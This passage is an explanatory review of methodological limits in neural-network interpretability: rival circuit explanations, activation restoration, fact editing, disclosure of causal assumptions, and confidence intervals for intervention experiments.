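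- (x₁ or x₂) and not (x₁ and x₂)
- (x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)

Both give the same outputs but compute different intermediate values.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. First, they listed every circuit (a subset of the neurons and connections) that could do the task alone, and every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate variables with 100% interchange accuracy. Both algorithms fitted the network, with 159 perfect matches in total.

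The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. The table gives the medians, excluding networks in which the search found no explanation.

| Search | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and their interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithms matched to neurons | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and a group of neurons.

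These counts probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. They include the same algorithm found in different neurons, and two circuits count separately even if one is the other plus an unnecessary neuron. A task with only four possible inputs (apart from added noise) also gives the tests little chance to rule out explanations. Richer tasks may leave fewer rival explanations. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, though it did not fall significantly further beyond four gates.

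Larger networks can still contain many valid circuits. A search found 3,209 in just the last few small layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Language models are far too large for such a search, and Sutter and colleagues proved that sufficiently flexible maps would make almost any algorithm fit.

A successful restoration can similarly leave rival explanations open. Suppose restoring the representation of "table" at the last piece of a split word brings back the answer "wood". The model may normally rebuild the word there and use it to find the material. Or it may normally get "wood" from separate associations with "ta" and "ble", and use the restored whole-word state only because it handles whole words in canonical prompts. The restoration would succeed under either explanation. Removing any rebuilt word from split prompts that the model already answers correctly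 could help distinguish them, since this should harm its answers only under the first explanation. Even that test could miss a rebuilt word if other components compensated for its loss.

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who wants to predict or control a model's behaviour, but a claim about how the model normally produces its answer needs stronger evidence.

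### Locating a fact and editing it

These two aims can diverge widely in fact editing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that knowing which layers recovered a fact when restored was almost no help in choosing the best layers to edit.

This result is compatible with the restoration experiments. If an edit can create a new route to an answer, as work by Makelov and colleagues suggests, it may succeed at many layers that never stored the original fact.

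On this account, a fact could still be stored where restoration suggests, but that place wouldn't necessarily be the best one to edit. Conversely, a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there if edits at other layers work just as well.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers state the assumptions that connect an intervention's result to a claim about mechanism. They distinguish validation, which shows what changed after the intervention, from identification, which explains why that change supports one particular mechanism. The idea comes from econometrics, where researchers are expected to explain why their data justify a causal conclusion.

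Under the proposal, the abstract would say whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. A numbered section would list the assumptions and the evidence for each. The authors would also test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it. For a restoration on split words, the list might include these assumptions:

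- Later layers treat the patched state as they would treat a natural one.
- The patch doesn't work through a dormant route.
- Later components don't hide or exaggerate the effect.
- The score measures recovery of the intended word and not a general shift in the output.

Lin and Liu searched ten papers, including their main text, for such statements. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Lin and Liu judged that none fully tested whether its causal claim could be false. They then extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no dedicated section.

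The larger audit adds little to the smaller one, because its coders worked from titles, abstracts and other metadata, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text has such a section. The two coders also agreed on how to classify the disclosure of assumptions for only 57% of the papers. Neither audit shows how common the problem is in the field, because the samples were not random. A dedicated section is also an imperfect measure of quality. The subspace study by Makelov and colleagues counted as only partial disclosure, even though its main purpose was to test what a patch can show.

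Disclosing assumptions would help reviewers find the weak step in an argument, but it can't make an assumption true. Several mechanisms might also be compatible with the same list of assumptions. Lin and Liu recognise that disclosure sections could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for specific assumptions and ways to test them.

### Confidence intervals for interventions

Many patching results also rest on small samples, and researchers may check the results repeatedly and stop when they look convincing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a statistical method for this problem. The researcher declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score that ranges from 0 to 1. The method then gives a confidence interval for the average score across all those inputs and interventions.

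If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, a simple 95% interval extends on either side of the measured average by

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

For 84 prompts, this margin is about 15 percentage points. A researcher who tests 48 layers and reports the best one has to divide the 0.05 by 48, which widens the margin to 21 points. Labiosa and colleagues' experiment had these numbers of prompts and layers, and the best layer of Qwen2.5-14B rescued 82% of the examples. Its interval would reach down to 61%, well below the 73% average for the first third of the network, so the data don't establish that the best layer was better than the early ones. However, this interval is conservative, and a direct comparison on the same prompts would be more sensitive.

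Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks at the results. The simplest version has a margin of about 7 points after 2,000 tests. Another version accounts for how much the scores vary. It reduced the margin to about 0.5 points in an experiment that restored groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests needed to establish at least 90% | Tests needed to establish at least 95% |
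|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

The method makes these estimates precise, but it doesn't show which group of heads is the model's mechanism, since a group of 3 and a group of 13 both pass the 95% threshold. The guarantee also applies to recovery values clipped between 0 and 1. If half the prompts had a recovery of −50% and the other half 50%, the true average would be zero, but the clipped average would be 25%.

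The result also depends heavily on which interventions the researcher declares. In a second experiment, Asiaee simplified a network for recognising handwritten digits by keeping the 256 of its 512 hidden units whose activations varied most. The simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being replaced with its value from another image. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%. Replacing more units is a more severe test, but it may also create less natural states, and the confidence interval doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop. Asiaee describes the method as a solution to estimation, not identification. More tests give a more precise estimate of what an intervention does, but they don't show whether the model works that way without the intervention.
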